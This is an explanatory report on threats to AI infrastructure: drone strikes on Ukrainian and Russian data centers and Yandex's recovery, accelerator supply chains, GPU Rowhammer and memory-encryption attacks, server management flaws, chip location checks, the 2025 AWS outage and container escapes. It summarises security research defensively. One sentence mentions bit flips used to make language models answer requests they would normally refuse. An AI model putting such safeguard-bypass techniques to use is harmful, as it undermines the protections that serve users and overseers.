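Accounts differ on when Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centers began. Lupa.cz's *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*, a Czech report from October 2026, dates systematic attacks to autumn 2025. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* cites Reuters as describing a campaign over the month before October 9, 2026. There may have been scattered strikes in 2025, but the concentrated wave began in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Russia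 damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies from September 23 onwards.

Many reports of individual strikes come from Russia's Defence Ministry. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, lists the ministry's claims, including hits in September on several Kyiv data centers and a telecommunications center, and in early October on a bank's data center. The ministry says that the sites served Ukraine's armed forces or intelligence services. These claims come from one side in the war and don't establish what was in the buildings or how badly the strikes damaged them.

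The effects on civilian services are better documented. CNews reports that several Ukrainian internet and hosting providers had problems after the strikes of late September. The Free Press Journal reports that one attack briefly cut off 100,000 households from the internet and that some data centers suspended operations. Popular file-sharing sites also went offline temporarily because their servers were in damaged buildings.

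These reports describe damaged buildings and interrupted services, but they name no AI service that failed in Ukraine and give no figure for lost data. A country under attack has good reason not to publish which of its data centers still work, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that AI services kept running. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground, but the move was still under way when Ukrainian drones began to hit Russian data centers.

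### Three Yandex sites in four days

According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, drones started a fire at a Yandex data center in Sasovo, about 300 kilometres from Moscow, and the whole site shut down. Yandex's cloud had power problems from about 1:31 a.m. on October 8. The data center shares its grounds with a machine-tool plant that supplies Russian defence companies, so the attackers may have been aiming at the plant, the data center or both.

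The shutdown made an availability zone of Yandex Cloud unreachable. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* reports that Yandex told customers to move their work to its other zones, but that the outage also limited their ability to create new virtual machines and databases there. Customers who had not already set up machines in another zone therefore had trouble following the advice.

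On October 9, a second attack disabled several modules of Yandex's data center in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. Akinina (2026), *"Яндекс" сообщил о состоянии дата‑центров*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster's news site, dates the attack to the morning of October 8. That is very likely a mistake, because The Insider and the business newspaper Vedomosti both give October 9, and Akinina's report, itself published on October 9, links to a news story about the damage from earlier that day.

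The third strike, on the night before October 11, completely shut down the Yandex data center in Vladimir. At about 4 a.m. Moscow time, Yandex Cloud recorded power failures in one zone, according to *После атаки дронов на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил работу большинства сервисов* (2026). Jauns.lv's *Алиса замолчала* reports, citing the regional governor, that the attack also put two electrical substations out of action and temporarily left about 5,000 residents without power. By that morning, crews had restored about 80% of the electricity in the affected areas, but the data center stayed down because the strike had also damaged Yandex's own infrastructure.

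The Free Press Journal, citing Kyiv Post, reports that the Vladimir site has 40 to 50 megawatts and room for up to 2,880 racks. These figures closely match a zone of 40 megawatts and 2,800 racks that Yandex Cloud (2026) had opened by March. If it is the same site, Yandex lost its newest zone about seven months after opening it, and the zone's separate power supply and network did not protect it from a drone.

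On the day of the strike on Sasovo, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russia was hitting Ukrainian data centers and that Ukraine was responding in kind. He did not explicitly claim the strike, but his statement comes close to an admission.

### How long Alice and YandexGPT were down

Users had trouble with Yandex's mail, file storage and payments, and a monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in 24 hours, although Yandex said on October 8 that its main consumer services were still working. Many other companies rented servers in the same cloud, so Russian Railways, several banks and a number of news sites had problems too.

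On October 9, before the attack on Vladimir, Alice's team announced that the strikes on Sasovo and Kaluga had made some functions unavailable and might delay answers, according to Kommersant's *В работе «Алисы» произошел сбой после атак на дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026).

The Vladimir strike disrupted more than 80 services, The Free Press Journal reports, including Alice, video calls, the smart-home platform, and the cloud's virtual servers, storage and databases. It also disrupted the company's speech recognition, its software for reading text in images, and the interface through which other companies use YandexGPT, Yandex's large language model. These details come second-hand from Kyiv Post. The outages from the three strikes overlapped, so it is hard to tell which site caused which failure.

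Yandex Cloud announced on October 14 that two versions of YandexGPT and two of the models behind Alice were available again, according to Vesti.ru's *Yandex Cloud*. If the interface failed completely on October 11, it was down for about three days, which would reduce availability over a year to 99.2%. If the trouble began with Sasovo, it lasted up to six days. Neither figure is exact, because "disrupted" may mean that some requests still got through.

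Yandex Cloud also hosts Chinese open-weight models, and the notice lists versions of DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that had become available again. A customer who kept one of them there as a backup for YandexGPT would have had little protection.

On October 14, customers still couldn't use batch inference, in which they submit many requests together and collect the answers later, or dedicated models, which run on servers reserved for one customer. The web search service that programs use would take delayed jobs only between midnight and 6 a.m. Yandex warned that it might also limit how much more capacity customers could use.

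A shortage of working machines would explain most of these restrictions. Yandex had copies of its models, but it seems to have used the surviving servers mainly for people waiting for an answer. The night hours fit this explanation. Valery Stromov, who heads the Alice business, had told Forbes in September that night traffic was about a tenth of the daytime level and that an automatic system moved idle servers to training in the evening (quoted in CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях*, 2026). A company that trains and serves on the same machines can also postpone training after an attack and use the capacity to answer users, but Yandex has not said whether it did so.

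Alice took longer to return to normal than the YandexGPT interface. The week after the strikes, the assistant could again write texts, create images and work with files, and its mode for difficult questions was back, according to *«Яндекс» восстановил значительную часть функций «Алисы AI»*, an article on the Belarusian news site KV.by. Engineers had also restored alarms, timers and reminders on its smart speakers, functions that a drone strike hundreds of kilometres away could disable. Phone calls through the speakers still didn't work, and children's stories were unreliable.

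### What Yandex moved and what it lost

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that Yandex quickly moved its key systems to backup sites it had already prepared, and that his ministry helped it find more sites, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках*. Yandex also arranged with three other cloud companies, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to transfer its customers' work faster, and made its own cloud free until the end of October.

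Yandex then built a new zone in 13 days, which one of its managers said would normally take months. The newspaper Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) summarizes the December 2 broadcast in which the company described this work. A new location opened on October 23, by which time Yandex had restored access to 90.47% of the data stored in its cloud. Customers could again create virtual machines and use the company's AI tools, according to the Russian business news agency Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 90% хранившихся данных клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026). Key consumer services were not fully back until the end of the month.

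On November 10 Yandex announced that it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the remaining 2.84%. It attributed the loss to severe equipment damage and customers' lack of backups on its platform. It said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* observes that this explanation seems to put part of the blame on the customers. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out.

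It isn't clear what the 2.84% is a share of. Tom's Hardware reports Yandex's figure as a share of customer data, while The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. The difference could be large. If the figure refers to all customer data and the damaged sites held a third of it, about 8.5% of the data at those sites is gone. A percentage of data also doesn't show how many customers lost something important, because a small database can matter more to a business than a large video archive.

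Yandex Disk, which stores consumers' files, did much better. Yandex had placed copies of each file at different sites, so it could deliver a file as long as one copy remained accessible. Recovery still took several weeks, because engineers had to reassemble racks of storage drives and rebuild parts of damaged files. By November 30 they had restored access to 99.99% of the data, and Yandex had confirmed no case of losing every copy of a file.

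Yandex first restored access to money and transfers in its payment service, leaving loans and transaction histories for later. The records of customers' balances had survived because they, too, were stored at several sites. Its taxi drivers temporarily went back to taking orders by phone and receiving addresses by text message. The company has since prepared three ways of running the taxi service with limited resources. In the most restricted one, it would focus on finding a driver and passing on the order.

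Restoring the services was much faster than repairing the buildings will be. According to The Moscow Times, Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, or until the spring of 2027. Until then, Yandex has to rely on its remaining capacity and whatever it can build or borrow. It has not published the location of its new zone, and satellite images of four of its cloud data centers are blurred on its own maps.

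### Supercomputers and soot

Yandex had three supercomputers at the damaged sites, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. All three use Nvidia's A100, a 2020 GPU that sanctions make very hard for a Russian company to replace. Yandex uses them to train its language models and to run services such as machine translation. Right after the Sasovo strike, Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire that the two machines there had probably not survived. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations on October 16, expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the chips would be hard to replace.

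Later in October Yandex said that none of the three machines was damaged and that it was installing them at new sites. The claim that the strikes destroyed them is therefore unconfirmed. Yandex's shares had fallen after the attacks, and it had a strong motive to reassure customers and investors. Still, its denial is plausible, because a data center can be unusable while much of its equipment is intact. According to CNews, Yandex gave no date for restarting the machines, so the strikes interrupted their work even if every chip survived.

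Another unconfirmed claim is that the cooling systems drew in soot from the fires and ruined servers that the drones had missed. This is physically possible. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* describes one of the company's newer data centers, which cools its racks with outdoor air year-round. Smoke from a nearby fire can enter such a building if the air intakes stay open. Soot can then clog fans and filters, and some of it conducts electricity or corrodes metal. But Yandex attributes the lost data only to severe equipment damage, which fire, water or the explosions could equally have caused.

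### Strikes after October 11

On October 14, after the attack in Vladimir, a drone hit a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Martin describes the site as still under construction. If so, the strike affected the bank's future capacity more than its current services. According to The Moscow Times, the Yandex and Sberbank sites that Ukraine hit in October had about 11% of Russia's data center capacity.

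On the night before October 18, a drone struck a data center of the internet company VK near St. Petersburg. VK said that its services remained available. It also owns VK Cloud, one of the three providers that had agreed days earlier to take in Yandex's customers. It isn't known whether their data was in that building, but moving to another Russian provider did not put them out of range of drone strikes.

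On November 2 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that requires commercial data center operators in Russia to hold 10% of their capacity in reserve. Vedomosti reports that the reserve is for a list of approved services, which the government wants to keep available during internet shutdowns and attacks on data centers. A company whose AI service isn't on the list may find it harder to rent replacement machines after a strike, because operators will have less capacity to sell.

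Russia also continued its strikes in Ukraine. Its Defence Ministry claimed a hit on MKM Telecom's server rooms without saying where they were, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. On the night before December 2, Russian drones attacked a data center in Dnipro. The ministry said the Ukrainian military used it for communications and to process intelligence and satellite images. When CNews reported the attack, it was not known how badly the site was damaged or whether the owner could repair it.

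## Scarce chips and hardware flaws

After a fire or a drone strike, an operator can buy cables, pumps and concrete from many suppliers, but accelerators from very few. The wait for new accelerators can determine how long an AI service runs at reduced capacity. Chips in use are also a security risk, because an attacker who gains access below the operating system may be able to read or change the model without causing an outage.

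### From design to delivery

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators, but other companies manufacture them. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites a figure of almost 90% for Nvidia's share of the GPU market. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs, as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which that figure doesn't include. In 2025 TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, and its share of the most advanced chips was even higher. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but adapting a chip to another company's process can take a year or more.

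TSMC prints the finest chip patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and these machines need regular service. The Match Act, a US bill aimed at Chinese chipmaking, would require toolmakers to seek US permission before servicing restricted machines, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

A wafer, the silicon disc that holds many chips, spends at least three months in the factory. Meanwhile, memory companies take about half a year to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes, and SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025.

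TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Most of this work happens in Taiwan. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Finally, server manufacturers add circuit boards, networking and cooling, and test the finished racks.

An order started from scratch would therefore take more than half a year even if every factory had spare capacity, which they usually don't. Some buyers of Nvidia's H100 waited nearly a year in 2023, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their 2026 HBM output before the year began.

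TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours of the strong earthquake that hit Taiwan on April 3, 2024. A blockade would be much harder to withstand, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and its chip factories also need foreign chemicals and spare parts.

### Why a destroyed cluster may stay lost

Insurance can pay for a destroyed cluster of accelerators, but it doesn't get replacements delivered sooner. How quickly the operator recovers depends mostly on what it had already ordered. Suppose a company loses 20,000 accelerators and is due to receive 5,000 a month for its expansion. It can use those deliveries to replace the lost accelerators in four months, but this delays its expansion by the same amount of time. A company with no orders waits the full lead time, unless it can rent accelerators or has some in reserve.

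The replacements may not fit the old building either. Manufacturers stop making older models within a few years, and current racks draw so much power that a hall built for air cooling may not be able to cool them. If the building is gone too, the chips may arrive before there is power to run them, because new transformers take years to get. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that a 100-megawatt AI site needs about 2,700 tons of copper and 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel. A company under sanctions, such as Yandex with its A100s, may have no legal way to replace its chips.

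A halt in chip production affects running services much more slowly. Suppose that an operator has 100,000 accelerators, that 5% of them fail for good each year, and that no new ones arrive. After t years the operator has

N = 100,000 × 0.95^t

At a loss of 5% a year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would shrink to about 97,500 after six months and 95,000 after a year. An operator that had planned to double its fleet in that year would have fewer than half of the 200,000 accelerators it expected. Users would probably notice higher prices, tighter usage limits and postponed products well before they noticed more failures. The 5% is an assumption, but even at 10% the operator would have 90,000 accelerators after a year.

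This changes if the same crisis also destroys a data center. An operator that lost 30,000 accelerators during the halt could not replace them by redirecting deliveries, because there would be no deliveries to redirect.

### How one flipped bit ruins a model

While a model is serving, its weights are stored in the accelerator's memory. Ordinary security software runs in the operating system, which assumes that memory keeps whatever a program wrote there. An attacker who can break that assumption doesn't need a flaw in the operating system.

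Rowhammer is an attack of this kind. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes it. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and some bits can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 before the next refresh. Researchers had known for over a decade that this could happen in the main memory of ordinary computers. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues were the first to show it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation GPUs.

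They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested. One can be enough, because of how computers store weights. A common format uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the number is

w = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

Most weights are small, so the highest bit of their exponent is 0. If that bit flips to 1, the exponent rises by 16 and the weight grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and outweighs the other terms in every sum it enters.

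Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models, repeating the attack up to 50 times per model and hitting a different weight each time. In the worst case for each model, a single flip cut average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%. Eight attempts were usually enough. Two of the four flips they tested caused this damage, both in the highest exponent bit, while the other two fell in the fraction and did almost no harm. These are small, older models, and the experiment doesn't show how easily a flip would ruin a large language model. An operator would also quickly notice a model that stopped giving useful answers. Subtler changes worry security researchers more, and one earlier project used bit flips to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse.

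The attacker must use the same GPU as the victim, which is possible on some clouds where several customers take turns on one GPU. In the experiment, the attacker's and the victim's data also had to be in the same section of memory. A company that rents whole servers for its model doesn't share its GPUs with strangers. Nvidia's systems for splitting a GPU into separate partitions, or reserving it for one protected customer, also keep the attacker's data apart from the victim's.

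The A6000 has a defence called error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair a bit flip. It is off by default. Turning it on uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% in the tests. These losses are modest, but they give a provider that sells GPU time a reason to leave ECC off, and customers rarely see the setting.

### Attacks that followed in 2026

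An attacker can damage a model with random bit flips but can't easily steal it that way. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead targeted page tables, the records that determine which parts of GPU memory each program may use. They corrupted their own program's page table, which gave them access to all of an A6000's memory and let them read a language model's weights.

They could also change code. Altering one instruction in an Nvidia software library cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights did not change, so an operator who regularly compared them with a clean copy would have found nothing wrong. The attack could also give an ordinary user full control of the host computer, even if nobody else was using the GPU. A customer who rents a whole virtual machine already has full rights inside it, so this matters most where a provider runs several customers'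 programs under one operating system.

Lin and colleagues again assumed that ECC was off, and found two cloud providers that offered the A6000 or the smaller A4000 with it off by default. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took over the host, but the feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach was switched off.

ECC seemed to stop all of these until September, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported far more flips. With ECC off, four Nvidia workstation GPUs had between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the original GPUHammer tests. The A6000's ECC appears to protect memory in blocks of 16 bytes. It can repair one flip in a block and detect two, but with three or more it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. Two flips almost never occur in the same block when flips are rare,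 but at these higher rates the tests produced 387 double flips and two triple flips.

With ECC on, the attack caused an error on the A6000 that the hardware could detect but not repair about once every hour. Each one stops all programs on the GPU until someone resets it. If errors come on average T hours apart and recovery takes R hours, the fraction of time lost is

R / (T + R)

With T = 1.02 and R = 0.3, a typical recovery time in a cloud, that is 22.7%, or about five and a half hours a day. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host with ECC on, after about four days of searching for usable errors. A defender has time to notice such a long search, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise would be suspicious. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it omits errors that the hardware silently miscorrects.

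The attack can also wear out hardware. When a memory row has an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces it with a spare, and after nine such errors in one section it reports itself as defective. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that dishonest customers could use this to claim free replacements. An operator short of accelerators could lose one it needs.

None of these attacks has yet worked on the accelerators in large AI clusters, which use HBM. GPUHammer caused no flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on any of the HBM GPUs it tested. GPUs of the A100's class and later can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. But the lack of flips may be due more to the attack methods than to the memory. Better access patterns raised the number of flips per gigabyte on the same model of GPU about 7,000-fold in just over a year.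 Nvidia has warned that several generations may be affected, including those with HBM. Stronger error correction or memory that counts accesses to each row would be safer, but operators can't add either to chips they already own.

### What encrypted memory does not hide

Cloud customers also have to trust whoever owns the machines. Hardware-protected computing, which vendors call confidential computing, is meant to reduce that need. The processor runs the customer's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory it encrypts so that even the cloud's administrators can't read it. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation, which is a statement about the machine and its software, signed with a secret key in the hardware. An AI company could use confidential computing to place its weights on a rented accelerator without letting the owner copy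 them.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on TEEs from Intel and AMD. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The data was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so repetitions revealed information about the secrets being processed. The researchers used this information to recover keys, in some cases including the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines.

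With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation. The researchers used this to run unprotected AI work on Nvidia GPUs while the check showed that protection was on. They did not have to break the GPU's own encryption. A customer who relied on the attestation would have sent weights or private conversations without knowing that the machine's owner could read them.

The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. It was also the first such attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of main memory. But SecurityWeek reports that an attacker must have physical access to the server. The people best placed to do it are a data center's owner, its technicians, or anyone who handles the machine before installation. AI companies that rent most of their computing must trust many such people. SC Media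 reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, so for now operators have to rely on guards, cameras and sealed equipment as well as encryption.

### A second computer inside the server

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own software and network connection. Administrators use it to remotely restart a machine, reinstall its software or check its temperature, even when the main processor is off. Security software on the server can't detect an intruder in the controller, because the controller works beneath the operating system.

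Many manufacturers buy the controller's software, MegaRAC, from the company AMI. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium announced that an attacker could get past MegaRAC's login without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirmed the flaw on two server models, including the HPE Cray XD670, which companies use for AI. Network World lists Nvidia, AMD and Supermicro among MegaRAC's other users, though not all their servers necessarily had the flaw. Dell's servers use different software and did not have the flaw.

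An attacker needs a network path to the controller. Operators are supposed to keep controllers on a separate management network, which an intruder would first have to break into. Eclypsium still found about 1,000 controllers directly on the public internet, though it did not check whether each one was vulnerable.

An intruder with access to the controller could install hidden software, reboot a server endlessly or damage its circuit boards. Someone who can reinstall a server's software could also alter the program that serves a model or copy the model's weights from the server's disks. Eclypsium adds that commands sent to every controller on the same management network could disable many servers at once. Engineers might then have to repair the servers one by one, and any with damaged boards would need new parts.

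AMI and HPE released patches in March 2025, but installing them takes servers offline, so operators have a reason to wait. On June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the flaw, gives federal agencies until July 16 to act. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's listing is better evidence of a real threat than Eclypsium's warnings, because Eclypsium sells protection against such flaws. But neither the listing nor the official record names a victim, so they don't show that anyone attacked an AI service this way.

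Patching doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who got in earlier. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious controller software could stay on a rented cloud server when it passed from one customer to the next. An AI company that rents whole servers avoids sharing a GPU with strangers, but it still depends on the provider to check the controllers between customers.

### Backdoors and location checks

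Governments also argue about whether chipmakers could control their chips after sale. Nvidia designed its H20 accelerator to comply with US limits on exports to China. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature.

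Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. His argument applies even to a switch meant for legitimate use, because anyone who steals the key or breaks into the system that sends the stop command could shut down the chip. The accusation remains unproven, but outsiders can't easily verify the denial because they can't inspect every circuit and piece of software in a modern accelerator.

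The US proposals are meant to catch smuggling. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* quotes an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has.

A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, the farthest a signal can travel through fibre and back in that time. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its signing key to a machine near the server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports, from two unnamed sources, that Google's parent company already tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect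 them from theft.

Nvidia has developed its own location check, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions, and customers install the software themselves. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, not from a GPU, so it doesn't defeat this check directly. But it does show that an owner who has physical access and a motive to cheat, as a smuggler does, can be dangerous.

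The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after it takes effect to require some mechanism for detecting diverted chips, such as location signals or on-site inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the bill's wording clearly supports this objection.

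The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but a recent company announcement supports it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. By December 4, Eastland reports, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

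A feature that only reports a chip's location gives an attacker fairly little. Breaking into it could reveal where accelerators are, which would help a thief or a military planner, but would not let the attacker switch them off. The software also needs access to the machines it monitors, so a flaw in it could give an intruder a way in. Reber's objection applies much more strongly to Foster's next plan. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster intends to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a licence to operate and must verify it before they connect.

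Such a check could cause clouds that otherwise share little to fail together if the licensing system went down. If the check ran only when chips start, chips already serving users would keep working through an outage. The danger would be greatest after a blackout, when a whole site restarts and every chip needs its licence at once. A designer could reduce the risk by letting chips run for some weeks on their last valid licence, but a smuggled chip would then keep running for just as long.

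## Shared control systems and shared machines in the cloud

A licensing system for chips would create a new way for separate clouds to fail at the same time. Each cloud already has shared systems whose failure can disrupt many of its own customers at once. Its control plane records which machines exist, who may use them and the addresses where other programs can find them. If an accident or an intruder corrupts one of those records, an AI service can fail even though all its accelerators are healthy, for example because its software can't find a database or renew a login.

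### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The best-documented case is an outage that began in Amazon's Northern Virginia region late on October 19, 2025, and lasted most of the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

DynamoDB spreads its traffic over a large fleet of load balancers. A program called the planner regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, run in three availability zones and apply the plans to DNS. Before an enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

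That night one enactor was unusually slow, and by the time it reached the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region, its check was out of date. Another enactor had already applied a much newer plan and begun to delete old ones. The slow enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the other enactor then deleted. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time the address no longer pointed to any servers, and the automation couldn't repair it. Running the enactors in three zones protected them against a power cut in one zone, but not against a flaw in the rules they shared.

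Engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. Amazon had trouble starting new virtual machines for much longer. Its management software needs DynamoDB to renew a claim, called a lease, on each physical server. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but Amazon couldn't start new ones on a server whose lease had expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish, which created more work. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

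New machines could now start, but many had no working network connection because the system that distributes network settings also had a backlog. Load balancers tested these machines too early, marked them as faulty, and then marked them as healthy at the next test. The repeated changes overloaded the testing system, which began to take working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers stopped the errors by switching off automatic failover, which is meant to protect customers from faulty machines.

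The outage also affected other regions. Customers of Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, couldn't run queries with one type of login anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. Amazon's support center moved to another region as planned, but then received invalid account data and locked out legitimate customers. Amazon says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began, although DynamoDB itself was unreachable for less than three of those hours.

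The AI search service Perplexity went down during the outage, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly blamed AWS. Amazon's assistant Alexa also stopped working for many users. Losing a database or login alone can make an app fail, so neither failure shows that an accelerator or a model stopped working.

No attacker was involved, but an intruder with the authority to change those DNS records could have caused the first failure on purpose, and much of the rest would have followed with no further action. They could also have chosen the busiest hour and deleted the records again once engineers restored them. Amazon disabled this DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and it is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. These changes make an accident less likely, but they don't stop someone who has an operator's permissions.

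An earlier accident shows how far such rights extend. In February 2017, an authorized employee following an approved procedure entered one part of a command incorrectly and removed far more storage servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. Someone who had stolen that employee's account could have given the same command. Defenders may also lose the tools they need to respond. After another outage in Virginia, AWS (2021) explained that one internal network carries its monitoring, internal DNS, authorization services and part of the control plane for virtual machines. When that network became congested, engineers lost some of the monitoring data they needed to find the fault.

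### Containers and the customers who share a machine

Customers may share a single machine as well as a control plane. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the others. A container holds only a program and the files it needs, and shares the machine's operating system with the other containers. AI hosts use containers widely because they start quickly and waste little memory.

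In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container into the shared operating system. An intruder with full control of that operating system can read the memory and files of every other container on the machine, including model weights, prompts and answers. The intruder can also change the answers or shut the service down. Many machines store credentials for other systems, which may let the intruder reach other servers or the control plane.

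In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz announced an escape of this kind (CVE-2025-23266) in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit needs extensive rights on the machine to set up a container, and a customer who supplied a malicious container could gain those rights. Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8. Wiz, which sells protection against such flaws, estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable, but this includes environments where unrelated customers don't share machines. Wiz had also found another escape in the same toolkit in 2024, and Nvidia's first fix for it was incomplete.

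Brackett (2026), in *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, points out that a flaw in such a popular component affects customers whichever cloud they use. Two competing clouds with separate control planes could therefore be open to the same attack on the same day. The consequences depend on whether the container is the only barrier between customers. If a provider gives each customer a separate virtual machine, an intruder who escapes from a container finds only their own data, and would also need a flaw in the hypervisor to threaten other customers.

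Wiz also examined how well AI hosting companies keep their customers apart. In 2024 it published results on three of them:

- At Hugging Face, which hosts models that other people upload, the researchers ran their own code through a model they had uploaded. They then gained rights in the shared cluster that could have exposed other customers' models.
- At Replicate, which runs customers' models for a fee, they reached a queue that several customers shared. They could have read other customers' prompts and changed the results.
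- At SAP's AI Core service, they gained administrator rights over a cluster and access to customers' files and cloud credentials.

All three companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them privately. Internal services trusted requests from inside the cluster, so the researchers hadn't needed a flaw in the container software. Hosting a customer's model often means running the customer's code, so a host has to treat that code as hostile even if the customer pays. Three successful tests don't show how common such weaknesses are, since researchers rarely publish failed attempts.

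### Stolen credentials and signing keys

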